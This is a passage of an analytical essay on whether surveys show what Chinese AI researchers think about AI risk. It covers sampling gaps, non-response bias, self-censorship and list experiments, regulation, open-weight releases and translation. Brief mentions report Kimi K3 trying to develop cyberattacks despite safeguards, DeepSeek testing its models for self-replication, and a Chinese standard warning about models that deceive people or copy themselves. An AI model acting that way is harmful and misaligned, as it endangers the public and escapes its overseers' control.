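The 2023 poll suggests that many supporters of regulation were not very afraid. In it, 86.04% of respondents expected large models to have a positive effect on society. If everyone answered both questions, at least 77% expected a positive effect and also wanted a mandatory framework. Some of them may still have feared a disaster, but their support for the framework doesn't show whether they did.

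Chinese regulation also deals mostly with other dangers. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026) that rules from August 2023 require companies to show that their public-facing models uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and respect people's rights. A technical standard from 2025 lists 31 kinds of risk, covering content, discrimination, fair dealing, individual rights and reliability. When the students in Beijing said in 2024 that their government should regulate AI, they may well have had rules like these in mind. A researcher who wanted such rules enforced more strictly might be worried about fraud or illegal content and have no opinion about extinction.

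China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document, now covers loss of control over AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls its second version a comprehensive statement of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. That version added the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the effects of AI on the labour market, and it kept the Communist Party's focus on information content. A Chinese expert who supports regulation today could have any of these risks in mind.

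The 2019 survey has a similar difficulty. Zhang and colleagues asked how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage 13 problems carefully over the next ten years, on a scale from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). The table gives the average scores for graduates of Chinese and American universities, with the number of answers in brackets.

| Problem | China | United States |
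|---|---|---|
| Safety of self-driving vehicles | 2.69 (31) | 2.62 (35) |
| Failure of critical AI systems | 2.58 (22) | 2.57 (43) |
| Autonomous weapons | 2.57 (25) | 2.41 (38) |
| Accuracy of medical diagnosis | 2.54 (26) | 2.33 (34) |
| AI aligned with human values | 2.53 (23) | 2.19 (31) |
| Data privacy | 2.50 (24) | 2.57 (42) |
| Fake and harmful content | 2.42 (20) | 2.48 (37) |
| Bias in criminal justice | 2.39 (24) | 2.69 (47) |
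| Bias in hiring | 2.34 (23) | 2.25 (36) |
| US–China competition | 2.26 (17) | 1.90 (39) |
| Cyberattacks | 2.17 (23) | 2.34 (38) |
| Unemployment from automation | 2.16 (25) | 2.12 (35) |
| Surveillance | 2.10 (27) | 2.50 (30) |

Both groups rated nearly every problem on the list as important. Chinese graduates rated AI that is safe and aligned with human values higher and surveillance lower, but the margin of error on such gaps is about 0.4 points, so either could be due to chance. The list did not include extinction. The closest problem was the failure of critical systems, and the questionnaire's examples were a regional power cut lasting several days and a trillion-dollar market crash.

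In the same survey, 68% of respondents wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. The survey's definition of that research included making systems more robust and trustworthy, so someone who only wanted self-driving cars to recognise pedestrians in fog could agree. Zhang and colleagues plot the average answer of Chinese graduates but don't give it as a number. They found no significant difference between Asian and American graduates. Chinese graduates reported knowing less about the subject, with an average familiarity of 1.98 out of 4 (42 answers) compared with 2.48 for Americans (56 answers).

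Western support for regulation is just as hard to interpret. GovAI's *Increasing Consensus AI Requires Careful Management* reports overwhelming agreement with that idea among 13,350 people in the United States and ten European countries in early 2023. Such broad agreement doesn't show which respondents fear extinction. A more useful survey would ask which harms the rules should prevent, and whether respondents would accept slower progress or lower profits to prevent them.

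### Sharing research and trained models

The closest evidence on open-weight release also comes from 2019. Zhang and colleagues asked how openly researchers should share seven parts of their work, on a scale from 0 ("it doesn't matter") to 5 ("it must be shared every time"). A 3 meant that researchers are encouraged to share, and a 4 meant that they need a very strong reason not to.

| Part of the research | All | China | Asia | United States | Europe |
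|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline of methods | 4.81 (172) | 4.79 (19) | 4.78 (55) | 4.80 (42) | 4.86 (42) |
| Results | 4.63 (174) | 4.62 (21) | 4.59 (51) | 4.52 (38) | 4.85 (53) |
| Detailed methods | 4.52 (161) | 4.38 (21) | 4.45 (51) | 4.46 (42) | 4.62 (37) |
| Algorithms | 4.30 (153) | 4.08 (24) | 4.25 (51) | 4.37 (31) | 4.38 (34) |
| Code | 3.74 (143) | 3.72 (25) | 3.92 (50) | 3.40 (35) | 3.94 (33) |
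| Training data | 3.54 (173) | 3.36 (25) | 3.61 (57) | 3.30 (46) | 3.67 (33) |
| Trained model | 3.46 (143) | 3.67 (18) | 4.04 (45) | 3.25 (30) | 3.29 (41) |

Chinese graduates favoured sharing trained models slightly more than American graduates did, but the gap of 0.42 points is smaller than its margin of error of about 0.7. The difference between Asia and the West is clearer, but it comes mainly from Asian countries other than China. Without the 18 Chinese answers, the Asian average rises from 4.04 to about 4.3.

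The question was also about the situation in 2019, when the controversial model was GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages because it feared misuse. The survey mentioned no dangers and presented sharing as a matter of how researchers publish their work. A respondent might have favoured sharing models so that others could check published results, but still not want a company to publish a model that could help build a biological weapon.

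When the survey did mention possible harm, about 59% of respondents agreed that institutions should practise pre-publication review, and 33% disagreed. This review meant a discussion of at least an hour, involving the lead and senior authors, that could end in a decision not to publish part of the work. Zhang and colleagues don't break these answers down by country, so the results don't show whether Chinese graduates agreed.

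### Why a company's releases don't reveal its staff's views

Chinese companies now publish far more powerful models. In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Tech Policy Press's *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* cites a US and UK government analysis that found K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop cyberattacks. One might conclude that Moonshot's engineers see little danger in publishing such a model.

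But Moonshot has other reasons to publish its models. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) explains that companies short of advanced chips gain from publishing a model, because developers around the world can improve it and make it run more efficiently. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic earn money by selling access to models that only they control. Whether a company publishes its models is therefore weak evidence of how much it worries about AI risk.

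The Chinese state has its own reasons for supporting open release. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, Beijing treats open weights as a hedge against chip bans, a way to build up its domestic chip industry, and a way to spread Chinese technical standards to poorer countries. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source the day after K3's launch. An engineer could work for a company that publishes its models despite having argued against a release.

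Engineers may also think AI is dangerous without thinking that their own release adds much to the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term marginal risk for the increase in risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If a criminal can already download a model that writes working malware, a second model of equal ability may make little difference. The US and UK governments judged leading Chinese models to be well behind the best American ones at cyberattacks, so Moonshot's staff could have reasoned this way about K3. But the comparison is imperfect, because safeguards are easier to remove from a downloaded model than from one that runs on its maker's servers.

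Published safety tests would be better evidence of what a company thinks, but there are few. When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it said it had found no substantial increase in danger over existing models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. But Zhang, Kodama and colleagues write that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber abilities without publishing the results.

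The AI Safety Governance Framework acknowledges that people could misuse open models, so some Chinese experts do see a risk in them. The framework doesn't show how many researchers agree or how serious they think the risk is.

In July 2026 Beijing announced draft export controls that CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, described as a possible shift away from China's support for open weights. If the final rules stopped companies from publishing their best models, Chinese laboratories would look more cautious even if none of their engineers had changed their minds.

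## Whether the samples can speak for Chinese researchers

Some people doubt that the existing surveys show what Chinese AI researchers think. They argue that a few hundred answers from people who chose to take part can't show whether these researchers are worried about catastrophe, and they make no claim either way.

The pollsters Corvino and Li acknowledged that publicly accessible survey data on Chinese views of AI is rare. In the comments on their post on the Alignment Forum, a website about AI safety research, a reader asked the pair why they thought students in Beijing worried less than Americans and Europeans. One of them cited several other Chinese polls but added, "we don't have nearly as much data from China". The reader still wondered how comparable the surveys were.

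A survey can misrepresent Chinese AI researchers in two ways. Its sampling frame may leave some of them out, so they never get an invitation. Or the researchers who answer may hold different views from those who were invited but didn't answer, which is called non-response bias. A larger sample fixes neither problem if the surveyors find the extra people in the same way.

### Whom each channel misses

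The conference surveys went to people who had recently published. Zhang and colleagues wrote to 2,652 authors in 2019. In 2023 Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from the previous year's papers at five conferences and in one journal, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. A Chinese engineer who works on making training runs cheaper may produce nothing that these conferences would accept, or may have an employer who wants to keep the work secret. Company staff who do publish are also harder to recruit. When Grace and colleagues compared respondents with nonrespondents, people working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents.

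Preprints need no peer review, so sampling from them reaches more people. O'Donovan and colleagues chose a preprint archive partly because company researchers use it, and they wrote to every author listed on a paper, including junior ones. But they only looked at papers submitted between January 2020 and 23 February 2024. Many of the interns in their mid-twenties who now do much of the work at Chinese laboratories had probably not written a preprint by then. Their contact list also included scientists from other fields who only apply AI tools.

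Zeng and Sun invited eminent scientists through four Chinese scientific bodies. This method favours people with long careers and a public reputation, and misses most young engineers. Zeng and Sun write that these invitations brought in 63 experts, which is also the number of respondents with honours. Either everyone invited accepted or the figure includes only those who did, so the number who declined is unknown.

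Their WeChat link is the only channel in any of the surveys that could easily reach a Chinese engineer who publishes nothing. About 152 respondents said they worked in AI research and development, but nobody could check this. The link spread through the surveyors' acquaintances and a public announcement, so it missed anyone these didn't reach. Friends often think alike, so people who heard of the survey from one another may tell us less than the same number of strangers would.

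Corvino and Li's campus forums reached students who may become researchers, but they missed everyone who had already left university for a company.

The surveys with a known list of invited people leave out engineers who don't publish. One survey may have included these engineers, but it has no list of who was invited. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that researchers will become harder to hear from as companies, which have reasons to be secretive, take over more of the field.

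### How many Chinese authors are missing

Of the respondents who told O'Donovan and colleagues where they worked, 8% named China and 11% named the United Kingdom. China almost certainly has at least as many AI preprint authors as Britain, so Chinese authors must have been less likely to answer than British ones. An unpaid, English-language questionnaire from a London university may have appealed more to people in Britain.

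The size of the shortfall depends on how many of the invited authors worked in China, which O'Donovan and colleagues don't report. The table shows the shortfall under three assumptions about that number, given about 301 Chinese respondents out of 3,765.

| Assumed share of invited authors in China | Chinese respondents expected | Missing | Chinese response rate compared with everyone else's |
|---|---|---|---|
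| 10% | 377 | 76 | 78% |
| 20% | 753 | 452 | 35% |
| 30% | 1,130 | 829 | 20% |

If a fifth of the invited authors worked in China, for example, the sample has 60% fewer Chinese respondents than their share of the invitations would predict, and authors in China were about a third as likely to respond as authors elsewhere.

The shortfall makes the Chinese answers misleading only if the missing authors hold different views, but people who answer when most of their colleagues don't are more likely to be unusual. For instance, the Chinese respondents may be more comfortable in English or have more foreign friends than their colleagues, and either could affect what they have read about AI risk.

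### Two margins of error

Even a random sample this small would leave a good deal of uncertainty, which pollsters usually express as a 95% interval. If they drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share.

O'Donovan and colleagues found that 3% of respondents worldwide named existential risk as their main worry. If the figure were also 3% among the roughly 300 who worked in China, that would be nine people, with a 95% interval from about 1.6% to 5.6%. The true share could therefore be about half that figure or nearly twice it.

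A comparison between countries is even less certain, because both figures have a margin of error. About 940 respondents worked in the United States. If 5% of them and 3% of the Chinese respondents had named existential risk, the difference could easily be due to chance. So even a published breakdown by country could have revealed only a fairly large gap.

The second example is Zeng and Sun's finding that 72.13% of the scientists with honours saw an existential risk in strong AI, compared with 68.41% of all respondents. Only 61 scientists had honours, and 44 of them saw the risk, which gives a confidence interval of roughly 60% to 82%. Since 68.41% lies well inside it, the survey can't show whether eminent scientists were any more or less worried than everyone else. Zeng and Sun would have needed around 560 scientists with honours to tell 72% from 68%.

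Both intervals assume a random sample, which neither survey had. O'Donovan and colleagues chose at random whom to invite, but those invited decided whether to answer, and the researchers themselves call their approach convenience sampling. Zeng and Sun did not use random selection at any stage. The real uncertainty is therefore larger than the intervals show, by an amount that can't be calculated.

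### What silence can hide

Suppose a surveyor asks 1,000 Chinese engineers whether AI could cause a catastrophe. One hundred answer, and 60 of them say yes. From these answers alone, the share of all 1,000 who think so could be anywhere from 6%, if the other 900 would all have said no, to 96%, if they would all have said yes.

Nobody believes either extreme, but ruling them out takes an assumption about the people who didn't answer. It could be that their views aren't too far from those of the people who did, or that there is a limit to how strongly someone's opinion affects their chance of answering. If engineers who would say yes are three times as likely to answer as those who would say no, the 60 yeses represent half as many engineers as the 40 noes, and the true share of yeses is 33%. If those who would say no are three times as likely to answer, it is 82%.

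| Assumption | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 96% |
| 40–80% of the silent engineers would say yes | 42% | 78% |
| One side is at most three times as likely to answer | 33% | 82% |
| One side is at most twice as likely to answer | 43% | 75% |
| One side is at most 1.5 times as likely to answer | 50% | 69% |

The argument over AI Impacts' 2023 survey is largely about which of these assumptions is reasonable. Its response rate was 15%, and 47% of respondents asked its most widely distributed extinction question gave a probability of at least 10%. Without any assumption, the share of everyone invited who would give such an answer could be anywhere from 7% to 92%.

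One commenter on AI Impacts' Effective Altruism Forum post about the results thought it implausible that response rates differed even threefold by views on risk, because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. Response rates differed by at most about 1.5-fold between demographic groups, such as academics and company staff. The commenter guessed that views on risk made no more difference than that, in which case a reported 40% might really be 30% or 50%.

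This is a sensible guess for the whole sample, but it uses the size of the difference between kinds of people to estimate the size of the difference between opinions. A group with its own reasons for staying silent could easily fall outside the range.

Zeng and Sun's survey has no response rate, so it doesn't allow even this calculation.

### AI Impacts' checks and their critics

AI Impacts has done more than the other surveyors to look for non-response bias. It offered payment, sent at least four reminders and described the subject vaguely, so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to open the survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace also responds to the suspicion that unworried researchers quit when they saw questions about extinction. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% finished the survey. Even if everyone who left early or skipped the extinction question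 had been among the least worried, the median probability of extinction would still have been 5%.

Another check is to look at respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, since strong feelings about the subject are unlikely to have drawn them to the survey. Their median was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is good evidence that committed worriers did not produce the worldwide median. It is weaker evidence about the share of researchers who gave high probabilities, because Grace and colleagues found a median of 9% among those who had thought about the question a lot. If such people were overrepresented, the survey could overstate how many researchers see a large risk and still have the right median.

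The critics mostly object to the low response rate. A commenter called lilly wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that unworried researchers may never have opened the survey, and that several medical journals refuse surveys with response rates below 60% or 65%. Lilly wanted to believe the results but did not think they should change anyone's mind much, and suggested inviting about 4,000 people and paying each respondent $100. Someone replying on behalf of the survey said that AI Impacts had tried paying $100 the year before and that, if anything, fewer people had answered.

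Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them took the viewpoint of people who fear an AI apocalypse. AI Impacts accepts that some people refuse for such reasons but thinks there are few of them. In its 2024 survey, it let people who declined say why. Only 12 out of tens of thousands did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent the effects they expected such research to have. Twelve responses are far too few to show how common that motive is.

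AI Impacts in turn criticises the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which it says had a response rate of 4% and reported no effort to measure non-response bias. O'Donovan and colleagues give a rate of 7.6%, but the 4% counts only the questionnaires they analysed. They acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer them.

### Whether the checks hold for Chinese respondents

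AI Impacts found that people in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as invited authors in general, but the rate in China could be much lower. If half of the invited Asian authors were in China, and those elsewhere in Asia were as likely to respond as the average invited author, those in China would be only 68% as likely. The payment service prevented some participants from receiving any reward, but Grace and colleagues don't say which countries this affected.

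AI Impacts argues that the shortage of Asian respondents makes its worldwide estimate of extinction risk too low, if anything, because people educated in Asia gave a higher median probability of extinction. That is true only if the Asian researchers who didn't respond resemble those who did. In China, those who didn't respond could have been less worried, or could have preferred for political reasons not to give their opinions to a foreign survey.

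One of the checks does apply fairly well to the Asian respondents. Grace expects people educated in the United States to recognise her group and its interest in AI risk more often than people educated in Asia. If recognition had made worried researchers more likely to respond, the American-educated respondents should have looked more worried than the Asian-educated ones. They looked less worried on the extinction question, so recognition is unlikely to explain the Asian answers.

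The check on people who had hardly thought about the subject pooled respondents from all regions, but someone could use AI Impacts' published data to repeat it for respondents educated in Asia. O'Donovan and colleagues could count how many of the authors they invited worked in China, where a paper or email address gives an institution, and replace the assumed shares in the table above with a real one. They could also phone a random hundred of the Chinese authors who never replied and ask them two or three of the questions in Chinese.

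None of this would help with engineers who have never published. To reach them, a surveyor would need staff lists from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, or another list that isn't based on publications. But a company that handed over its staff list would know which employees might be taking part.

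## Whether political caution changes the answers

An engineer who suspects that an employer or an official could see their survey answers may misstate their views, or not answer, for fear of the consequences. Political scientists have tried to measure this self-censorship in China with questions about the government. No known study has measured it with questions about AI, so its effect on the AI surveys can only be inferred.

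### Skipping, hedging and the official answer

A cautious respondent can skip a question, choose "don't know" or a neutral option, or give the answer the authorities would like to hear. Skipped questions are easy to count. In Zeng and Sun's 2021 survey, apparently only two of the 63 scientists with honours skipped the question about existential risk. Neutral answers come from both cautious and undecided respondents, and readers can't tell from an official answer whether the respondent believes it.

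*The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026) compares four earlier studies of who avoids sensitive questions in Chinese surveys. Less educated people refused to answer more often, perhaps because they did not understand the questions. One study found that better-educated people were more likely to misreport their views, while another found misreporting among people with and without degrees. Cautious AI researchers would therefore probably give safe answers rather than skip questions, so the low number of skipped questions doesn't show that the scientists were candid.

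Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) argue in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* that sensitivity distorts someone's answer only under four conditions. The respondent must have in mind a person or organisation that might care about the answer, believe that it could find out the answer, believe that it prefers a particular answer, and expect to suffer for giving a different one. That person or organisation could be the government, an employer or the interviewer, and the consequence could be anything from embarrassment to prison.

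The students whom Corvino and Li polled in Beijing had some reason to think their answers could be traced to them, because the pollsters paid them through WeChat, whose accounts are tied to phone numbers that people in China register under their real names. Even so, surveillance was the students' most common first choice among the risks of AI, an answer that someone trying to please the authorities would be unlikely to give.

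### How a list experiment works

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without any of them having to reveal it. Suppose a surveyor wants to know how many Chinese engineers think their country should slow down its most advanced AI projects. She divides the respondents into two groups at random and shows the first group four harmless statements:

- I write code on most days.
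- I have lived in another country.
- I prefer to work at night.
- I read at least one research paper a week.

One group sees four statements. A second group sees the same four and a fifth, "China should slow down the development of its most powerful AI models." Each person reports how many of the statements they agree with, but not which ones.

If the first group agrees with 2.10 statements on average and the second with 2.55, the second group reports 45 more agreements per 100 people. Because the engineers were assigned to groups at random, both groups should agree with the harmless statements about equally often, so the extra agreements must come from the fifth statement. This implies that 45% of engineers agree with it. But someone who sees that a particular engineer answered "3" can't tell whether the fifth statement was among the three.

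The protection fails if someone in the second group agrees with all five statements or with none, because a count of 5 or 0 reveals their view of the fifth. Surveyors therefore try to combine statements that most people accept with others that few accept.

### What experiments in China have found

For *Making the List* (2023), Nicholson and Huang surveyed 1,602 internet users in China between April and June 2018. They asked about trust in the central and local governments, and about the removal of presidential term limits from the constitution that March. Every respondent answered direct questions and list questions, in random order. In the list on trust, the harmless items were neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users and the police.

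The table compares their results with those of three face-to-face surveys. The figures for the earliest, by the political scientist Wenfang Tang, come from Nicholson and Huang's article.

| Study | Year and method | Trust or support for | Asked directly | List experiment | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang | 2012–13, face to face | Central government | 92% | 88% | 4 |
| Li and colleagues | 2014 (direct) and 2015 (list), face to face | County or district officials | 37.8% | 23.4% | 14.4 |
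| Nicholson and Huang | 2018, online | Central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 |
| Nicholson and Huang | 2018, online | Local government | 72.3% | 67.0% | 5.3 |
| Nicholson and Huang | 2018, online | Removing the term limit | 59.6% | 37.0% | 22.6 |

Other online experiments produced larger gaps. According to Nicholson and Huang, Robinson and Tannenberg (2019) found that the share of people who lacked confidence in the central government was 25 percentage points higher than the share who said so directly, and Li, Shi and Zhu (2018) found a gap of 28 points for national leaders. Nicholson and Huang suspect that these figures are somewhat too high, because neither study weighted its results to correct for an unrepresentative online sample.

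The gaps are uncertain. Nicholson and Huang's list estimate of trust in the central government has a 95% interval from 56.3% to 97.0%, which includes the 90.4% who expressed trust directly. By a rough calculation, only their gap on the term limit is larger than chance would easily produce. Li and colleagues had far more respondents (12,156 for the list and 14,368 for the direct question), but their two figures come from different surveys a year apart. Their direct question also used a scale from 0 to 10, on which they counted 6 or more as trust. These differences may explain some of their gap.

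Nicholson and Huang also studied the 464 people who neither supported nor opposed the removal of the term limit when asked directly. The list experiment put support among them at 44.2%, which suggests that most were quietly opposed, though the interval runs from about 19% to 70%. Neutral answers in Chinese polls about AI could also hide opinions. In Corvino and Li's poll, for example, 21% of students were neutral or unsure about a pause in AI development.

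Other experiments found little sign of fear. *Who is afraid of the Chinese state?* (Stockmann, Esarey and Zhang, 2018) tested whether people's feelings about the state carried over to their opinion of a non-political advertisement. If thinking about the government frightened people, those reminded of it should have rated the advertisement worse. Instead, positive feelings about the state carried over. Hickel's *Support for government in China* quotes a description of another experiment, which compared an ordinary interviewer with a "CPC (Communist Party of China) treatment". People given this treatment did not refuse more questions or report more trust in the political system.

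These results don't necessarily contradict the list experiments, because people can overstate their trust for reasons other than fear. Nicholson and Huang found that people who adjust their behaviour to make a good impression overstated trust in the central government more than others did. People may praise the central government partly out of politeness. High earners also overstated their trust in both levels of government, whereas low earners did not. Well-paid AI engineers may therefore overstate their trust too, although Li and colleagues found gaps of similar size in almost every group they compared.

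### What the privacy costs

List experiments need a very large sample. Suppose the surveyor has 150 engineers in each group, and their counts have a standard deviation of 1, so a typical count is about one statement away from the average. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' averages is √(1/150 + 1/150), or about 0.115. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 23 percentage points either way, so the 95% range around her estimate of 45% runs from 22% to 68%.

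If a researcher asked 300 engineers a direct question and about half agreed, the standard error would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 300), or about 0.029, and the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. A list experiment, in which respondents report only how many statements they agree with, is less precise because only half of them see the sensitive statement and the harmless ones add random variation to the counts. It would need about 4,800 engineers to reach the same 6-point margin. The largest known survey samples of people doing AI work in China had about 300.

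Blair and colleagues use this kind of arithmetic to calculate when a list experiment is worthwhile. With 1,000 respondents, a direct question usually gives a more accurate estimate unless self-censorship distorts the answers by more than 5.5 percentage points. By the same formula, the threshold with 300 respondents is about 10 points. When they compared 30 years of list experiments on many subjects with direct questions, most distortions were below 10 points, though people overstated their support for authoritarian governments. For a survey of 300 Chinese engineers, a direct question about AI risk would therefore probably be better, even if some respondents censored themselves.

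Surveyors can reduce the margin of error by running two lists with different harmless statements. Each group sees the sensitive statement in one of the lists, so everyone responds to it. This halves the variance and would cut the surveyor's margin from 23 to about 16 points. Some respondents might still notice which statement she was interested in and hide their opinion.

### Whether AI risk is a sensitive subject

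The Chinese experiments concern trust in the people who govern the country. By comparison, it is fairly safe to say in China that AI could escape human control. Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk, and the country's AI Safety Governance Framework covers it. Scientists such as Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng have gone further and publicly warned of human extinction, and they have kept their prominent positions.

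Calling for slower AI development became more awkward in September 2026, when Chinese state newspapers attacked the American companies for requesting it. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, Thorbecke writes that China rejected the American warnings as "fearmongering". She also describes a 13 September essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, which does not mention extinction. Chen worried most that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could undermine social stability. His next concern was cyberattacks that collect personal data.

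Someone who wanted to stay close to the official position could still say that AI might get out of control. It would be harder to say that China should therefore slow down, because that now sounds like agreeing with an American campaign.

The dispute could not have affected any of the surveys discussed so far, because all of them finished before 2025, but it may have influenced what people told journalists in September 2026. That month, Chinese developers dismissed the American alarm as hypocrisy, and some engineers called an existential threat distant. Both opinions suited the official position. The speakers may well have been sincere, but a foreign reporter had no way to check.

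The same problem affects the 2024 poll of students. According to CNA's summary, Chinese policymakers see AI as powerful but governable. A student who only wanted to repeat that view would have said that AI does more good than harm, that the government should regulate it, and that it doesn't threaten humanity. Most of the students gave each of these answers.

### Which answers caution would change

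The table shows how political caution would probably affect answers from people in China. The entries are inferred from official statements and the conditions Blair and colleagues describe, not measured.

| Question | Safest answer | Probable effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause human extinction? | None before September 2026; since then, perhaps that people can manage the danger | Little in existing surveys; later ones may show too little worry |
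| Should AI development pause? | No, at least not in China | Too little support for a pause |
| Does AI surveillance worry you? | No, if the question is about the state | Too little worry, unless the question is about companies |
| Do you trust the government to manage AI? | Yes | Too much trust |
| Should researchers work on military AI? | Yes, if it is for China's armed forces, or no answer | Too much support and more skipped questions |

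Chinese researchers abroad may face political pressure from both sides. Among the Chinese graduates in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, those with family in China had a reason to express trust in its government and military, while those with American employers had a reason not to. The Chinese graduates' average rating of the Chinese government could therefore be too high or too low.

Some findings would hold even if many respondents censored themselves. Only 17.32% of the students in Beijing agreed that AI could threaten the human race. If caution lowered that figure by as much as it lowered reported distrust of the central government in Nicholson and Huang's study, 13.7 points, the true figure would be about 31%. Even a distortion of 28 points, the largest found in the experiments above, would leave it at 45%. A 13.7-point correction would lower support for government regulation from 85.3%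 to 71.6%, which is still a large majority.

The result on a pause is more fragile. Of the students, 35.16% supported one and 43.29% opposed it. A correction of 13.7 points would raise support to about 49%, above opposition. That correction may be too large for a 2024 poll, since a global pause was then a much less delicate subject than the central government. But a new poll that found little support for slowing down would be hard to interpret without a test for self-censorship.

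### Pressure in Western laboratories

Political caution skews a comparison between countries only if it distorts answers more in one country than in the other. If it hides 10 points of worry among both Chinese and American engineers, the measured difference between them is still correct.

American staff may also be cautious because of their employers. Until 2024, OpenAI used its exit documents to threaten departing employees with the loss of their vested shares unless they promised not to criticise the company. It dropped the threat after journalists reported on it. Such agreements affect public statements more than anonymous surveys, but an engineer who has signed one may hesitate to answer a stranger's questions about the dangers of the company's models.

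Social pressure can also make people sound more worried than they are. Field and colleagues found that an intelligence explosion was a regular topic at work in the leading American companies, and an employee there who thought the idea was nonsense might keep quiet. Among Western academics, the people who keep quiet may be those who take it seriously. It isn't clear whether these pressures raise or lower the average level of concern in Western surveys, so adjusting only the Chinese answers for political caution wouldn't make the comparison reliable.

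### Who could run a better survey

Chinese law limits what foreign researchers can do about this. Measures issued by the National Bureau of Statistics in 2004 bar foreign organisations and individuals from running social surveys in China themselves. They must work through a Chinese agency licensed for foreign-related surveys, and the statistics authorities must approve each project in advance. The measures also apply to surveys that foreigners pay for or help to run, and to those whose data go to foreigners.

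Approval could itself make respondents more cautious. The measures require the first page of the questionnaire to show the approving authority, the approval number and a statement that taking part is voluntary. An engineer who read this would know that a government office had seen the questions and might wonder whether it would also see the answers. The authorities also seem unlikely to approve a list experiment about trust in the Party.

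The rules on sending data abroad are probably a smaller obstacle. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires separate consent before an organisation sends someone's personal data out of the country. In March 2024, the Cyberspace Administration exempted most organisations that send data on fewer than 100,000 people a year from its security assessment and other formal procedures. A survey of a few thousand engineers would fall well below that limit, but the exemption doesn't cover sensitive data. The law defines sensitive data by the harm a leak could do, so identifiable answers about the military or the Party might count. The law does not apply to properly anonymised data. Anyone planning a survey now would have to check whether the law or the exemption has since changed.

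A survey would face the fewest legal difficulties if a Chinese university ran it with its own money and kept the individual answers in China. The university could ask about extinction, loss of control and safety testing, topics that officials also discuss, and publish the totals. Foreign researchers could suggest questions, but if they became partners in the study or received the raw data, the study would need approval as a foreign-related survey.

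## Whether the questions mean the same in Chinese and English

Even if both answer candidly, an engineer in Beijing and one in Boston may be answering different questions. Many English terms for AI risk have no exact Chinese counterpart, and some surveyors asked for a yes or no where others asked for a probability. Comparing countries requires measurement equivalence, meaning that a question measures the same thing in both languages or populations. Nobody has shown that the questions about AI risk meet this condition.

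| Chinese | Pronunciation | Literal sense | Usual English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 安全 | ānquán (ahn-chwen) | Peaceful and whole | Safety; security |
| 生存风险 | shēngcún fēngxiǎn (shung-tswun fung-shyen) | Survival risk | Existential risk |
| 存在风险 | cúnzài fēngxiǎn (tswun-dzai fung-shyen) | Existence risk; there is a risk | Existential risk |
| 失控 | shīkòng (shir-kong) | Lose control | Loss of control |
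| 对齐 | duìqí (dway-chee) | Line up evenly | Alignment |
| 强人工智能 | qiáng réngōng zhìnéng (chyang ren-gong jir-nung) | Strong artificial intelligence | Strong AI |
| 通用人工智能 | tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng (tong-yong ren-gong jir-nung) | General-purpose artificial intelligence | AGI |

### Safety and security

English-speaking AI researchers usually distinguish safety (harm an AI system might do) from security (attacks on the system). The Chinese word *anquan* covers both and also has a political use. *基于 AI“情绪价值”功能风险审视的高校网络思政治理* (蒋 and 郑, 2026), an article by two Peking University officials about students who confide in chatbots, uses it for data security and for "ideological security".

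A single official text can include all these senses. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote a Chinese standard whose title they translate as "Security Requirements". One passage tells companies to be cautious about models that can deceive people or copy themselves, which an American would call a safety problem. Another tells them to suspend users who enter illegal or "unhealthy" prompts three times in a row. An engineer who wants stricter *anquan* rules could have either kind of rule in mind.

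Translators have to render *anquan* as either "safety" or "security". When the Communist Party announced an *anquan* oversight system for AI in July 2024, Corvino and Li translated it as "AI safety oversight systems", but "security" would have been just as literal. Translating from English into Chinese can lose the distinction. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an English article, calls privacy leaks and disinformation "security issues" and puts "safety" first in developing superintelligence. A Chinese translation would probably use *anquan* for both.

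Because *anquan* can mean either safety or security, translation can affect survey results too. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 70% of respondents wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. A Chinese engineer who read the same question with *anquan* in it might agree because she wanted better protection against hackers. The survey's definition of AI safety research is arguably broad enough to include that.

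Respondents in China to the University College London survey had to choose for themselves between the English words "safety" and "security". O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers about people's greatest worry into categories that included "safety" (1.6%) and "security" (1.2%). Two Chinese researchers with the same worry about *anquan* could have ended up in different categories because one translated it as "safety" and the other as "security".

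### Existential risk

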